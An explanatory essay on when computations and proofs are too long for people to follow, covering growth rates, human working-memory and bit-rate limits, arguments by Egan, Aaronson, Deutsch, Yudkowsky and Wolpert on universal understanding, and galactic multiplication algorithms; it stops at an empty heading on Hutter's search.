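# When a finite computation is too long to follow, and what that means for AI explanations

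## What following a computation requires

A computation is a sequence of steps, each of which follows from the ones before it by a fixed rule. A processor adds two numbers, compares them, copies one to another place in memory or jumps to a different line of its program. None of these steps requires insight, and a person with pencil and paper can do any of them. In principle, then, a person could follow any program, but in practice people can follow very few to the end, because an ordinary processor carries out billions of steps a second and a person manages perhaps one. Some mathematical proofs are too long to follow for the same reason, including the machine proof of the Riemann hypothesis released in November 2026. If AI systems become far more capable than people, a similar question arises about whether people could follow the explanations those systems give.

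A result is *computable in principle* if some finite mechanical procedure yields it, with no limit on time or memory. Alan Turing, Alonzo Church and other logicians studied this notion in the 1930s and showed that no such procedure can settle certain questions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a finite agent must be able to carry out each basic step of such a procedure, but the number of steps has no bound. A result is *feasible* for a given agent if that agent can obtain it within its *budget*, meaning the time, memory and reading speed it has available for the task. The same sum may therefore be feasible for a telephone but not for its owner.

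### Trace, explanation, checking and understanding

To work out 47 × 36, a pupil first multiplies 47 by 6 (7 × 6 is 42, so she writes 2 and carries 4; 4 × 6 is 24, plus 4 is 28) and gets 282. She then multiplies 47 by 3, gets 141, and writes it one place to the left so that it stands for 1,410. Finally, she adds the two rows and gets 1,692. The complete record of these steps is the *trace*. The *explanation* is that 36 is 30 plus 6, so 47 × 36 equals 47 × 30 plus 47 × 6, and the second row moves to the left because the 3 stands for thirty.

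With two-digit numbers, the explanation saves hardly any work. With two 1,000-digit numbers, the explanation is still one sentence, but the same method needs a million single-digit multiplications. At one a second for sixteen hours a day, they would take about seventeen days.

*Checking* a result means establishing that it is correct. Someone who divides 1,692 by 36 and gets 47 has checked the product without reading the pupil's work. *Understanding* a result takes more, because it requires being able to restate the main idea, apply it to a new case and say what would fail if a step were missing. A pupil who understands long multiplication could work out how to do it in binary, and could explain that without shifting the second row to the left, the rows would add up to 423 instead of 1,692.

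A short account of a computation does not necessarily explain it. Every program is a description of its own trace, often a very short one. Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the smallest program that prints a given string of symbols, measures this kind of shortness. Suppose a five-line program looks for the factors of a 400-digit number by dividing it by every smaller number in turn. Someone who reads those five lines learns exactly how the machine will proceed, but not which factors it will find.

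### Growth rates and constant factors

Whether a trace is too long to follow depends mostly on how fast it lengthens as the input grows. Let n be the size of the input, such as its number of digits. Copying out n digits takes about n steps. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes about n² steps, since every digit of one number is multiplied by every digit of the other. Trying every setting of n on-off switches takes 2ⁿ steps, since each extra switch doubles the number of settings. The last column below assumes one step a second and a lifetime of 1.7 billion waking seconds.

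| Steps needed | n = 10 | n = 30 | n = 60 | Largest n that fits in a lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n | 10 | 30 | 60 | about 1.7 billion |
| n² | 100 | 900 | 3,600 | about 41,000 |
| 2ⁿ | 1,024 | about 1.1 billion | about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 30 |

Greater speed helps little when each added switch doubles the work. An agent a thousand times faster can handle about 32 times as many switches when the work grows as n², but only about ten more when it grows as 2ⁿ.

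The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares two similar-looking problems about whole numbers. The first is to decide whether two numbers share a factor. Euclid's method divides the larger number by the smaller, then repeatedly divides the last divisor by the last remainder. It needs at most five divisions for each decimal digit, so two 400-digit numbers take at most 2,000 divisions, which is tedious but feasible for a patient person. The second problem is to find the factors of a single number. A child could learn the simplest method, which is to divide by every smaller number, but for a 400-digit number that takes something like 10⁴⁰⁰ divisions, whereas the number of seconds since the Big Bang has only eighteen digits. Better methods exist, but there are 400-digit numbers that nobody is likely to factor with all the computers and algorithms now available, even though their factors are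 computable in principle.

Growth rates ignore *constant factors*, which sometimes determine which algorithm is faster. An algorithm that takes 1,000 × n steps has a better growth rate than one that takes n² steps, yet it is slower on every input smaller than 1,000. That input size is the *crossover point*, above which the algorithm with the better growth rate is faster. The crossover point can be much larger. An algorithm that takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰ × n steps, an example from the same encyclopedia entry, is slower than one that takes n² steps until n has about 300 digits. Even an algorithm with exponential growth can be faster on large inputs. One that takes 2 to the power 0.000001n steps needs only two steps at n = 1 million, where n² is a trillion, and it remains faster until n reaches about 51 million.

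Complexity theorists tend to call a problem feasible if some algorithm solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. Alan Cobham and Jack Edmonds proposed this criterion in 1965. It classifies practical problems quite well, but judging whether a particular person could follow a particular trace requires the actual number of steps, including the constant factors that the criterion leaves out.

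There is also no exact step at which a trace becomes too long. The mathematician Alexander Yessenin-Volpin wanted to admit only numbers that people can count to in practice, and he doubted that 10¹² was one of them. (At one number a second, counting that far would take about 600 lifetimes.) The philosopher Michael Dummett objected in 1975 that this idea is incoherent. He argued that people can count to zero, and that if they can count to some number they can count to the next, so by enough small steps they can count to 10¹², which contradicts the assumption that they can't. Rohit Parikh had already worked out a possible reply in 1971. He showed that for some enormous numbers, any derivation of the contradiction that doesn't use mathematical induction on the vague word "feasible" must have at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ lines, more than anyone could write out. This will not satisfy a reader who thinks the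 length of the derivation is irrelevant. On either view, a budget has no exact limit, so comparing a trace with it is meaningful only when the trace is many times too long or well within the budget.

### What a proof assistant does

Proofs have traces as well, though mathematicians rarely write them down. A published proof skips routine steps and relies on a trained reader to supply them. A *proof assistant*, such as Lean, Rocq or HOL, is software in which a person or an AI system writes a statement and its proof in a formal language, so that every step can be checked mechanically. The software breaks the proof into elementary inferences, and a small program at its core, the kernel, checks each one against the rules of logic. In the HOL family, the only way to produce an object of the type "theorem" is to apply functions that correspond to those rules, so a mistake elsewhere in the software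 cannot let a false theorem through. Formal proofs are usually longer than the informal ones they replace, and the ratio of the two lengths is called the de Bruijn factor, after the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn, who measured it. If the kernel is sound and accepts the proof, the statement follows from the axioms, even if nobody has read the proof. Somebody still has to read the statement and the definitions behind it, because the kernel cannot check whether they express what the mathematician meant.

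### A human budget

Memory is one limit on how much of a computation a person could follow in a lifetime. In the 1950s the psychologist George Miller estimated that people can immediately recall about seven items. *Real-time learning of predictive recognition categories that chunk sequences of items* reports that Nelson Cowan later summarized the data and put the number at four, plus or minus one, when experimenters prevent grouping and long-term memory from helping.

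Psychologists still argue about what kind of limit this is. *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* describes one theory in which memory has about four slots and, once they are full, people guess. In a rival theory, people can hold any number of items, but each becomes less precise as more are added. *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* adds that researchers disagree about how to define and measure the limited resource.

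*Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings* (Oberauer, 2019) reports experiments that are closer to tracing a program by hand. Participants memorized lists of words and were then tested on one word from each list. They made more errors as the lists grew, mostly confusing the right word with another from the same list and rarely with one from outside it. They remembered the words but lost track of where each belonged. A person following a program must likewise keep track of which value currently belongs to which variable.

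Paper can store most of what a person would otherwise have to remember, though looking things up takes time. The remaining limit is speed. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) gives the best-known estimate, which puts human thought and action at about 10 bits per second. A bit is a choice between two equally likely possibilities, so ten bits amount to one choice among 1,024. Meister, a neuroscientist, described the measure to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, as the number of binary decisions a person can make in a second.

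Typing illustrates the calculation. An advanced typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives 10 bits per second. When typists copy random letters, their speed drops sharply. Because finger movement could also limit typing speed, Zheng and Meister looked at tasks that separate taking information in from acting on it. A champion who solves a Rubik's cube blindfolded inspected it for about 5.5 seconds beforehand. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so he took in roughly 12 bits per second. The record for memorising binary digits, 1,467 in five minutes, is equivalent to 4.9 bits per second, and a record for memorising a shuffled pack of cards is equivalent to about 18 bits per second.

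Ten bits per second is a round number in the middle of a fairly wide range. Reading English, arguably the task in the survey most like following a written trace, runs at 28 to 45 bits per second.

The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that the estimate omits the unconscious signals the body uses to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that the rate would be vastly higher if they were included. He and a colleague later published the objection as *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*, which *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* (Cook, 2026) cites as an example of resistance to the claim. However, Sauerbrei called the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks, which include following a proof.

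Jiang (2026) raises a subtler doubt in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, a paper on brain-computer interfaces. The estimate counts only choices that change the outcome of a task, such as which key to press, and leaves out how the muscles carry them out. Jiang considers it still an empirical question whether the brain contains a faster inner stream of plans or meanings that never shows in behaviour. If such a stream exists, people may think faster than they type, but it would have to be much faster to change the conclusion here.

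Eighty years at sixteen waking hours a day is about 1.7 billion seconds. At 10 bits per second, that is about 17 billion bits, or roughly 2 gigabytes. Zheng and Meister assume a hundred years without sleep and still get less than 4 gigabytes. At the top reading rate of 45 bits per second, the eighty waking years come to about 9.5 gigabytes.

A referee who spent a full working year of 2,000 hours on one proof could take in about 9 megabytes.

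The budget counts bits of information, after everything predictable has been removed, so it can't be compared directly with the size of a computer file. A plain text file uses eight bits for each character of English, but each character carries only about one bit of information, so a budget of 2 gigabytes corresponds to about 17 gigabytes of ordinary text. Many traces are at least as repetitive as English.

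The budget is also crude because readers can skip steps and group items into larger units. Someone who sees why one pass through a loop leaves a total correct need not read the other million passes. A chess player or an algebraist can remember a familiar pattern as one item, while a beginner has to remember ten. Jiang makes a related point about language, that a short sentence can convey a lot because the speaker and listener already share so much background and the words only have to refer to it. An explanation can also be short because it relies on shared background, so it may fail with a reader who lacks it.

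Finally, people can share the work. A thousand readers can together read about 2 terabytes in their lifetimes. But sharing differs in kind from skipping and grouping, because no single reader follows the whole computation and each must trust the others about the rest.

Four questions can then be put to any computation that seems too long to follow:

1. How long is the trace, measured against a budget of about 2 gigabytes?
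2. Does anyone know a much shorter account that explains the result? Failure to find one does not prove that none exists.
3. Can someone check the result without following the trace, and what would that person have to trust?
4. What does a person who only checks the result miss, compared with one who understands it?

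## The claim that humans can understand anything given time

A person can take in at most roughly two gigabytes of information in a lifetime, which is very little by a computer's standards. Several writers hold that this limits only how much a person can understand, and that no subject is beyond human understanding. They argue that other minds may be faster or have better memories, but a patient person could eventually understand anything those minds understand. The argument starts from a result that Alan Turing published in 1936.

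### Universal machines

A *Turing machine* is an imaginary computer made up of a paper tape divided into squares, a head that sits over one square at a time, and a fixed table of rules. The machine is always in one of a limited number of states. At each step, it reads the symbol under the head and looks up the rule for that symbol and its current state. The rule determines which symbol the machine writes, whether the head moves one square left or right, and which state the machine enters.

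A Turing machine can add one to a binary number with three rules. The head starts on the last digit. If it finds a 1, it writes 0 and moves left. If it finds a 0, it writes 1 and stops. If it finds a blank square, it writes 1 and stops. Starting from 1011 (eleven), the machine changes the last two digits to 0 and the digit before them to 1, leaving 1100 (twelve). A person who had never heard of binary numbers could apply these rules perfectly without knowing they had added anything.

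That machine can do nothing else, but Turing showed that a single machine can do the work of all the others. To run another machine on this *universal* machine, someone writes the other machine's rule table on the tape in code, followed by the other machine's input. The universal machine then repeatedly finds the other machine's current state and symbol, searches the coded table for the matching rule, makes the change and records the new state. Its own rule table never changes and can be short. In 1962, Marvin Minsky published a universal machine with seven states and four symbols, so it has at most 28 rules.

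The argument about minds then runs as follows:

1. A universal Turing machine can run any program, given enough tape and time.
2. A person with a pencil and enough paper can act as a universal Turing machine, because following the rules takes no insight.
3. Every other mind, whether an alien or an AI system, works by running some program.
4. A person could therefore do, slowly, everything that the other mind does, so the two differ only in speed and memory.
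5. A person with enough time and paper could therefore understand whatever the other mind understands.

Turing proved that universal machines exist. He also modeled his machines on a human clerk doing calculations, so it is hard to deny that a person could act as a universal machine, provided they made no mistakes and had unlimited paper. The idea that minds run programs is an assumption, though a common one among computer scientists. The blog post *What It Means to Be Turing Complete (Part 2/3)* discusses a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that the human brain and AI models are approximate Turing machines. The conclusion that humans can understand anything given time needs a further assumption, that someone who can run a program can also come to understand what it does.

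### Egan, Aaronson and Deutsch

Greg Egan, an Australian science-fiction writer, made this argument to the philosopher Russell Blackford, who published an excerpt in *Interview with Greg Egan* (2009). Egan said that, apart from responding to outside events in real time, his 1988 Amiga 500 could run any calculation that his 2008 iMac could, if he had the patience to swap floppy disks all day. (An Amiga disk held 880 kilobytes, so a single gigabyte would fill nearly 1,200 of them.) He suspected that something similar holds for minds. Other beings might think faster or have more facts to hand, but they would think with the same general-purpose tools as we do. If billion-year-old aliens turned up, he said, people could understand whatever they had to say, "given enough patience, and a very large notebook".

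The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reached a similar view in *The Singularity Is Far*, a blog post about Ray Kurzweil's forecast that technology will soon let people transcend biology. Aaronson accepted that superhuman AI is possible, but he used the theory of computation to object to the idea that people would find it as incomprehensible as dogs find people. A *finite automaton* has states and rules but no tape to write on. It can tell whether a string contains an even number of 1s, but it cannot check whether brackets match in formulas of any length, because that requires counting without limit. Adding a tape removes that restriction and produces a Turing machine. Aaronson pointed out that no further improvement produces machines as far beyond Turing machines as Turing machines are beyond finite automata, because past a certain threshold every machine can simulate every other, and they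 differ only in speed.

He added that a human who thought 10,000 times faster than the rest of us would be impressive, but that we could still understand the history such people made by playing it in extreme slow motion. Someone who spent eighty years doing this would see about three days of the fast thinker's life. Aaronson also guessed that human-level AI was many centuries or even millennia away, which now looks wrong, but his point about the ceiling does not depend on the date.

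The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, makes the most ambitious version of this claim in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He argues that people are *universal explainers*, able to understand anything that can be explained. He is answering the astronomer Martin Rees, who speculated that parts of reality may be beyond human brains in the way that quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch replies that if brains lack only speed or memory, computers can supply more, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. If the obstacle is something that no automation could remedy, then Rees is claiming that the world is not explicable, which Deutsch regards as "tantamount to an appeal to the supernatural".

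### Finite paper and finite lives

A universal machine needs an endless tape. No person or computer has one, so strictly speaking both are finite automata with an enormous number of states. Egan's notebook is a fair answer to this in principle, since anyone who runs out of paper can buy more, but more time is harder to get. An Amiga 500 carried out about a million instructions a second. A person who worked through one instruction a second, for every waking second of their life, would cover about half an hour of the machine's work.

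You can't judge how long a program will run from how long it is. The Busy Beaver problem is to find the largest number of steps that a Turing machine with a given number of states can take, starting on a blank tape, and still stop. In *Complex Novelty* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher known for his warnings about superhuman AI, lists the answers for one to four states as 1, 6, 21 and 107. For five states he gives 47,176,870, which was a conjecture at the time and was proved by an online collaboration in 2024. A person doing one step a second for 16 hours a day could finish that run in a little over two years. A sixth state adds only two rules to the machine's table, but the longest six-state run found by 2008 already exceeded 10²⁸⁷⁹ steps.

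Egan could accept all of this, because he asked for patience without saying how much. But his exception for real-time events matters more than it seems to, because anyone who wants to understand an AI system's reasoning before acting on it has a deadline. A person working through even the Amiga's reasoning by hand would finish decades too late.

### Running a program without understanding it

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man in a room who knows no Chinese but has a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The man matches the shapes of the characters against his rules and copies out the replies they call for. His answers are so good that the people outside take him for a native speaker, but he understands neither the questions nor the answers. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding.

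Many philosophers and computer scientists answer that the man is only one component, and that the whole system, including the book and his notes, understands Chinese. Searle replied that the man could memorize the rules and do everything in his head, and that he would then be the whole system but still not understand Chinese. Some of Searle's critics say the man's brain would then contain a second mind, which understands Chinese although he does not.

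Philosophers still disagree about whether anything in the room understands Chinese, but Egan's conclusion does not follow on either view. Searle holds that nothing does, and his critics hold that something other than the man does. If the rule book contained the program of a superhuman mind, a person could follow every rule and still be unable to restate that mind's main idea. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, argues that an ant with billions of years and galaxies of notebooks could perhaps understand human civilization, but that the understanding would be in the notebooks rather than in the ant. Branwen also questions how the ant would have become good at using notebooks.

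Being able to run every program also doesn't guarantee having the right one. A reader who commented on *Interview with Greg Egan* compared two chess programs, Chessmaster and Rybka, running on the same hardware. Rybka was about 400 rating points stronger, so it would be expected to score roughly ten points for every one Chessmaster scored. A computer can switch to the stronger program as soon as someone installs it, but a brain has to learn instead, and Turing's proof has no bearing on what a brain can learn.

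Deutsch avoids this objection because he separates the ability to run any program, which brains and computers share, from the ability to create explanations, which he thinks a machine could have only if it were a person. He tentatively assumes that every true AI would be a general-purpose explainer, as people are. The Chinese room therefore does not refute his claim. But the separation also means that he cannot use Turing's result to support it, because no comparable theorem shows that a being able to explain some things can explain everything.

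Deutsch relies on analogies instead, including one with number systems. Roman numerals have no letter above M, for a thousand, so writing a million takes either a thousand Ms or a new symbol. With ten digits and the rule that a digit's place fixes its value, people can write every whole number. Deutsch thinks the human ability to explain arose in a similar jump, where a modest change extended a system from some cases to all of them. But the same ten digits cannot express one third exactly without a sign for fractions. A system can be universal for one class of things and limited in a wider class, and nobody has a list of everything that can be explained.

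### What a new concept can do

The defenders have a stronger argument when they point to the history of ideas. Problems that nobody could once solve become easy when somebody invents the right concept or notation. Elsewhere in *Aurealis interview 2009* (Blackford, 2010), Egan says that when scientists and mathematicians think about "advanced" concepts, they are mostly doing fairly simple things with unfamiliar ideas.

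*Complex Novelty* contains a good example, although Yudkowsky uses it for another purpose. As a boy he found a Rubik's cube and tried on and off for months to solve it. He then borrowed a book of methods and discovered that the cube couldn't be solved, because someone had taken it apart and reassembled it incorrectly. Checking by brute force that a cube is unsolvable would mean listing all of the roughly 2⁶⁵ arrangements that a solved cube can reach, which would take about 22 billion lifetimes at one a second.

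With the concept of *parity*, a person can see in a minute why turning the faces of a Rubik's Cube can't undo an exchange of just two pieces. A quarter-turn of one face moves four corner pieces round in a ring and four edge pieces round in another. Moving four pieces round a ring takes three swaps, so a quarter-turn amounts to six swaps, and any series of turns amounts to an even number. No rearrangement can come from both an even and an odd number of swaps. Exchanging two pieces is a single swap, so no series of turns can put them back.

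A person who has grasped parity understands why the cube is impossible and can use the same idea on other puzzles. The logician George Boolos found an inference that is too long for anyone to write out in one notation but short in another. Researchers have also extracted some concepts from a superhuman chess program and taught them to grandmasters.

Deutsch quotes Einstein's remark that his pencil and he were cleverer than he was. The pencil helped because Einstein could work something out on paper and then use the short result in his later thinking. A computer that runs for a week and prints "true" adds to its owner's knowledge, but may not provide any idea the owner can use in further thinking. Computers overcome human limits of speed and memory in getting results, but they help people understand those results only if someone can condense the computation into something short enough for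 a person to hold in mind.

Some long proofs cannot be condensed within a single formal system. Suppose a formula gave, for every provable statement, an upper limit on the length of its shortest proof. A computer could then decide whether any statement was provable by trying every possible proof up to that length. Turing and Church showed that no procedure can decide this for systems such as ordinary arithmetic, so no such formula exists. Therefore, however large a margin we choose, some provable statement has a shortest proof that exceeds the statement's length by more than that margin. A computer would run out of time and memory on such statements just as a person would. Stronger axioms shorten some of the proofs, but the same reasoning applies to the stronger system. A defender of Deutsch can fairly reply that nobody has shown that anyone would want these statements explained.

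### People who cannot learn linear algebra

In an online discussion of Egan's view, one critic objected that some people could learn to carry out the steps of a universal Turing machine but cannot be taught linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices. Such people, he said, cannot even represent certain problems that others solve routinely. He expected many subjects to be beyond every human brain in the same way, but admitted that for obvious reasons he could not give an example.

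Participants in such discussions offer mostly anecdotal evidence. A former tutor recalled a motivated adult pupil who never really grasped why one must do the same thing to both sides of an equation. Others replied that one tutor's failure proves little, and that the pupil might have learned this in a hundred hours, even if most people need only one. Dyscalculia, a specific difficulty with numbers, is harder to dismiss. One participant had met highly intelligent people who, without a calculator, could say only that 17 + 17 was somewhere in the twenties or thirties.

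Someone who sides with Egan can say that these people could learn in principle, but that discouragement or a short attention span stops them. This defence makes the claim hard to test, because any failure can be blamed on too little time. Learning curves would be better evidence than anecdotes. If a pupil stopped improving well short of mastery, despite hundreds of hours with several good teachers and different methods, the pupil would probably be missing something other than time. If the pupil kept improving, however slowly, Egan would be right about that pupil and that subject.

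Dyscalculia also fits neither half of Deutsch's dilemma. A bigger notebook does not cure it, yet nobody would conclude that arithmetic is inexplicable. It is an ordinary biological limit on what some brains can learn. Deutsch could answer that future technology might repair or extend the brain. That may be so, but his claim would then be about what people could become, and it would be little help to a reader who must understand an explanation with today's brain.

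Understanding can also vary in depth. In an early mailing-list message, *Re: PHIL: Counter-Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky imagined someone with no visual cortex, and no memory of what seeing was like, trying to comprehend an M. C. Escher picture. He thought the person could do it, but only intellectually, as a puzzle about which constraints fit together. He suggested that superhuman minds might casually invent things that a human with unlimited memory would need billions of lifetimes to comprehend even in this purely intellectual way. He compared the task to tracing the activity of the visual cortex neuron by neuron.

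### From chimpanzees to humans

By 2008 Yudkowsky had a firmer view. In *Complex Novelty* he says he would bet against anyone training a chimpanzee to solve a Rubik's cube, let alone to understand parity. He holds that some insights are out of reach for any brain without "sufficient size and sufficient design", that humans are not at the top of this scale, and that it probably has no top. He notes that Egan seems to believe the opposite. He gives little argument for his own view, saying the topic is too deep for the post.

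The post's closest thing to an argument uses the Busy Beaver problem, which no single algorithm can solve for every number of states. Yudkowsky takes this to suggest that each new record-holding machine behaves in some way that nobody could have reduced to the behavior of earlier ones, and therefore that deep insights may never run out. He calls the argument suggestive but inconclusive. Even if it is sound and the insights are endless, humans might be able to grasp every one of them.

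If chimpanzees cannot understand what humans understand, some other mind may likewise understand things that humans cannot. Defenders of the claim reply that the step from chimpanzee to human happened once and cannot happen again. They argue that chimpanzees differ from humans in more than speed, because they lack language and the ability to manipulate symbols according to arbitrary rules. These abilities let humans write things down, invent notations and build on what others had found, and the defenders hold that there is no second step of that kind. The theory of computation has a similar step. Adding a tape to a finite automaton greatly expands what it can compute, but adding a second tape does not expand it any further.

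Critics find it suspicious that the ability our ancestors needed to start farming would also be enough to understand everything. Such a coincidence would not be surprising for computation. A machine with only 28 rules can reach the upper limit of what any computer can compute, so a creature that evolved a little general symbol-handling for hunting or gossip might well reach it by accident. But nobody has shown that understanding has an upper limit, let alone one so easy to reach.

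Researchers could test part of this claim by trying to train chimpanzees to apply Minsky's 28 rules. If a chimpanzee applied them correctly for thousands of steps, it would have every ability that the computational argument requires but would presumably still not understand quantum theory, so the threshold for understanding would have to lie elsewhere. If chimpanzees could not follow the rules reliably, the idea of a single threshold would be somewhat more plausible.

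### Wolpert's question

In *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?* (2022), David Wolpert of the Santa Fe Institute raises a more radical doubt, that there might be things people cannot even frame a question about. A paramecium, a single-celled organism, cannot understand physicists' answers, and it has no notion of asking a question. Wolpert asks whether understanding physical reality requires tools of thought, as basic as the idea of a question, that people will never be able to imagine. He sets aside facts that are merely out of reach, such as how many cells a particular dinosaur had, and the unprovable statements that Kurt Gödel discovered, because people can conceive of both.

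Part of his case is that brain tissue uses more energy per gram than almost any other organ, so he expects natural selection to have given humans little more intelligence than they needed to survive on the savanna. It would be lucky if that were also enough for a complete science. He also uses Laplace's rule of succession. Under this rule, if n cases have all had the same outcome, the probability that the next will too is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Billions of species have lived on Earth, and every one except ours has lacked some ability needed to fully understand the world. With n in the billions, the rule gives a probability close to 1 that humans lack one too.

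Wolpert rightly calls this argument crude. The rule assumes that the next case is no different from the earlier ones in any relevant way, but humans are the only species known to do science. The biological argument is better, though writing and technology weaken it. Wolpert describes a feedback loop in which people use tools to extend their minds, then use their extended minds to make better tools. He doubts that this loop has given people any wholly new kind of ability, rather than strengthening the kinds they already had.

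Wolpert's most interesting evidence is the form of mathematics. Every proof anyone has written is a finite string of symbols from a finite alphabet, as is every sentence of ordinary language. Perhaps reality happens to fit the format that people evolved for talking to each other, or perhaps people cannot notice what does not fit. He suggests that an ant that could describe the world only in scent trails might be similarly impressed by how much of the world scent trails cover. He concedes that his own essay is also a finite string of symbols and may be incomplete for the reason it gives.

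Egan's argument would not apply to a mind that reasoned with infinitely long proofs, because no notebook could hold one. Mathematicians have defined machines more powerful than Turing's, and Wolpert describes an endless hierarchy in which each level can answer questions that the level below cannot. Nobody has built such a machine. Present AI systems run on ordinary digital computers, so a person with unlimited time and paper could reproduce whatever they do.

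The comparison with a paramecium still needs an answer, because a superhuman system might write down a concept as a finite string, in good English or mathematics, that no human could understand. The mathematician Richard Hamming, whom Branwen quotes in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, observed that there are wavelengths people cannot see and sounds they cannot hear, and that "maybe computers have thoughts that people cannot think". Cameras convert infrared light into pictures that people can see, but Deutsch and Wolpert disagree about whether every thought could be converted into one that people can think. Deutsch's charge of supernaturalism seems too strong here, since a paramecium's limits are natural. A fairer objection is that paramecia explain nothing, which makes them a poor guide to a species that already explains a good deal.

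### In principle and in practice

If a superhuman mind is a computation, then in principle a person with unlimited time, paper and accuracy could reproduce every step of it. It is a conjecture that this person could also understand everything the mind understands. Turing's theorem provides no support for this conjecture, but the history of ideas provides some, because people have often found concepts that made seemingly hopeless problems easy.

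In practice, a person can understand a result only if someone finds an explanation short enough for that person to follow, in concepts the person already has or can learn in time. No general argument can establish that every result has such an explanation. The useful evidence comes from particular results that people did not find, or could not have found, without a machine. Experts would need months to study each result, followed by a test of their understanding. If they kept passing as the machines improved, and the time they needed stayed roughly constant, Egan and Deutsch would be right for practical purposes. If the time grew with each generation of machines, people would eventually fall behind, even if someone patient enough could still understand any given result. Wolpert's question may stay open in either case, because a failure to find an explanation can always mean that nobody has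 thought of it yet.

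## Algorithms that win only on inputs too large to use

A trained reader can understand some algorithms well even though nobody could ever usefully run them. The computer scientists Richard Lipton and Ken Regan named these *galactic algorithms*, because nobody will use them on any data set on Earth. A galactic algorithm has the best known growth rate for its problem, but its crossover point, the input size at which it becomes faster than the alternatives, is usually larger than any input that will ever occur. In a few cases the crossover point is reasonable, but the gain is too small to justify programming the algorithm.

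### Multiplying large numbers

In 1962, Anatoly Karatsuba published a faster way to multiply than the school method. In 1971, Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen published a method that multiplies two n-digit numbers in about n log n log log n steps, compared with about n² for the school method. The logarithm log n is the number of times n can be halved before it reaches 1. When n is a billion, log n is about 30, and log log n, the logarithm of 30, is about 5.

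Their method treats each number as a polynomial. Take 47 × 36 again. With x = 10, the first number is 4x + 7 and the second is 3x + 6, so their product has the form ax² + bx + c. Three values are enough to find a, b and c:

- At x = 0, the factors are 7 and 6, so the product is 42.
- At x = 1, they are 11 and 9, so the product is 99.
- At x = −1, they are both 3, so the product is 9.

It follows that c = 42, b = 45 and a = 12. Setting x back to 10 gives 1,200 + 450 + 42 = 1,692. This took three small multiplications instead of the four needed by the school method. The reduction is much greater for longer numbers. The algorithm cuts each number into many chunks and uses the fast Fourier transform, a quick way to evaluate a polynomial at many points at once. It then multiplies the values in pairs. These values have about √n digits each, so it applies the same method to them, and repeats this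 on smaller and smaller numbers. Repeated square roots shrink a number very quickly (a billion, 32,000, 178, 13, 4), so there are only about log log n levels, and each level takes about n log n steps.

This algorithm is in everyday use. A post on Lipton's blog, *Integer Multiplication in NlogN Time* (2019), describes it as "far from being galactic". The free software library GMP includes it, and all the major computer algebra systems rely on GMP for large numbers.

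Schönhage and Strassen conjectured that the best possible method would take about n log n steps. Harvey and van der Hoeven found a method that fast 48 years later. Their method, described in *Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)* (2021), also cuts the numbers into chunks, but it arranges them in an array with many dimensions, using remainders to place each chunk. In a list of fifteen, for example, chunk 7 goes to row 1 and column 2 of a 3-by-5 array, because 7 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 and 2 when divided by 5. The arrangement works only if no two sides of the array share a factor greater than 1, so the method uses a different prime number for the length of each side.

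The fastest Fourier transforms need arrays whose side lengths are powers of two. The paper's main new idea, Gaussian resampling, lets the algorithm use them on arrays of other sizes. It lays a slightly larger array over the original, such as 16 by 16 over 13 by 11, and fills each new cell with a weighted sum of the old cells. The weights follow a bell curve, so the nearest cells count most. After transforming the larger array, the algorithm solves a system of linear equations to recover the transform of the original.

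With d dimensions, each level replaces an n-bit multiplication with many multiplications of roughly the dth root of n bits. Harvey and van der Hoeven proved that the work at each level is at most about 1,728/d times the work at the level above. They set d to 1,729, which makes this ratio less than 0.9998, so the total work is at most 5,000 times the work at the first level, however large n is. In the older method the ratio is 1, so the total keeps growing with the number of levels, but a billion-digit multiplication has only about five. The 5,000 is an upper limit that is good enough for the proof, and the true figure may be much smaller, but it shows how an algorithm with a better growth rate can have a worse running time.

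### Where the new method would win

An invented example shows how sensitive the crossover point is to a constant factor. Suppose that for inputs of n digits, the older method takes n log n log log n steps and the new one takes 10 × n log n, with logarithms in base 2. The new method is faster only when log log n is more than 10. Then log n must be more than 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and n must be more than 2¹⁰²⁴, which is a 309-digit number. The number of atoms in the observable universe has only about 80 digits, so nobody could write the inputs down.

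| Constant factor of the new method, relative to the old | Digits needed before the new method wins |
|---|---|
| 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 256 |
| 5 | about 4.3 billion |
| 6 | about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |
| 10 | about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ |

Even for a number with one digit for every atom in the observable universe, log log n would be only about 8, so removing it could never speed up a multiplication by more than about eight times. The new method would therefore be useful for a few very large calculations if the factor were 5, and useless if it were 10.

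The threshold in the actual paper is far larger than any of these. For numbers with fewer than 2 to the power 1729¹² bits, the algorithm uses any convenient older method. Since 1729¹² is about 7 × 10³⁸, just writing down the threshold number of bits would take about 2 × 10³⁸ digits. The published version can't be faster than older methods below that size, and it might not be faster until well above it. Harvey and van der Hoeven wanted the most direct proof they could find, so they did not try to make the threshold small.

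They outline seven changes that together would reduce the 1,728 to just over 8, so that nine dimensions would be enough. If the same formula still gave the threshold, it would fall to 2^(9¹²) bits, a number with about 85 billion digits. That is still far too large to be practical, but the exponent would be smaller by a factor of more than 10²⁷ without any new theory. Harvey said in 2019 that they hoped further refinements might make the algorithm practical for numbers with "merely billions or trillions of digits". In October 2026 OpenAI proposed a variant with a very slightly better growth rate, which would disprove the conjecture that n log n is the limit. The variant builds on the same technique, so it has the same practical problem.

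### Hutter's search

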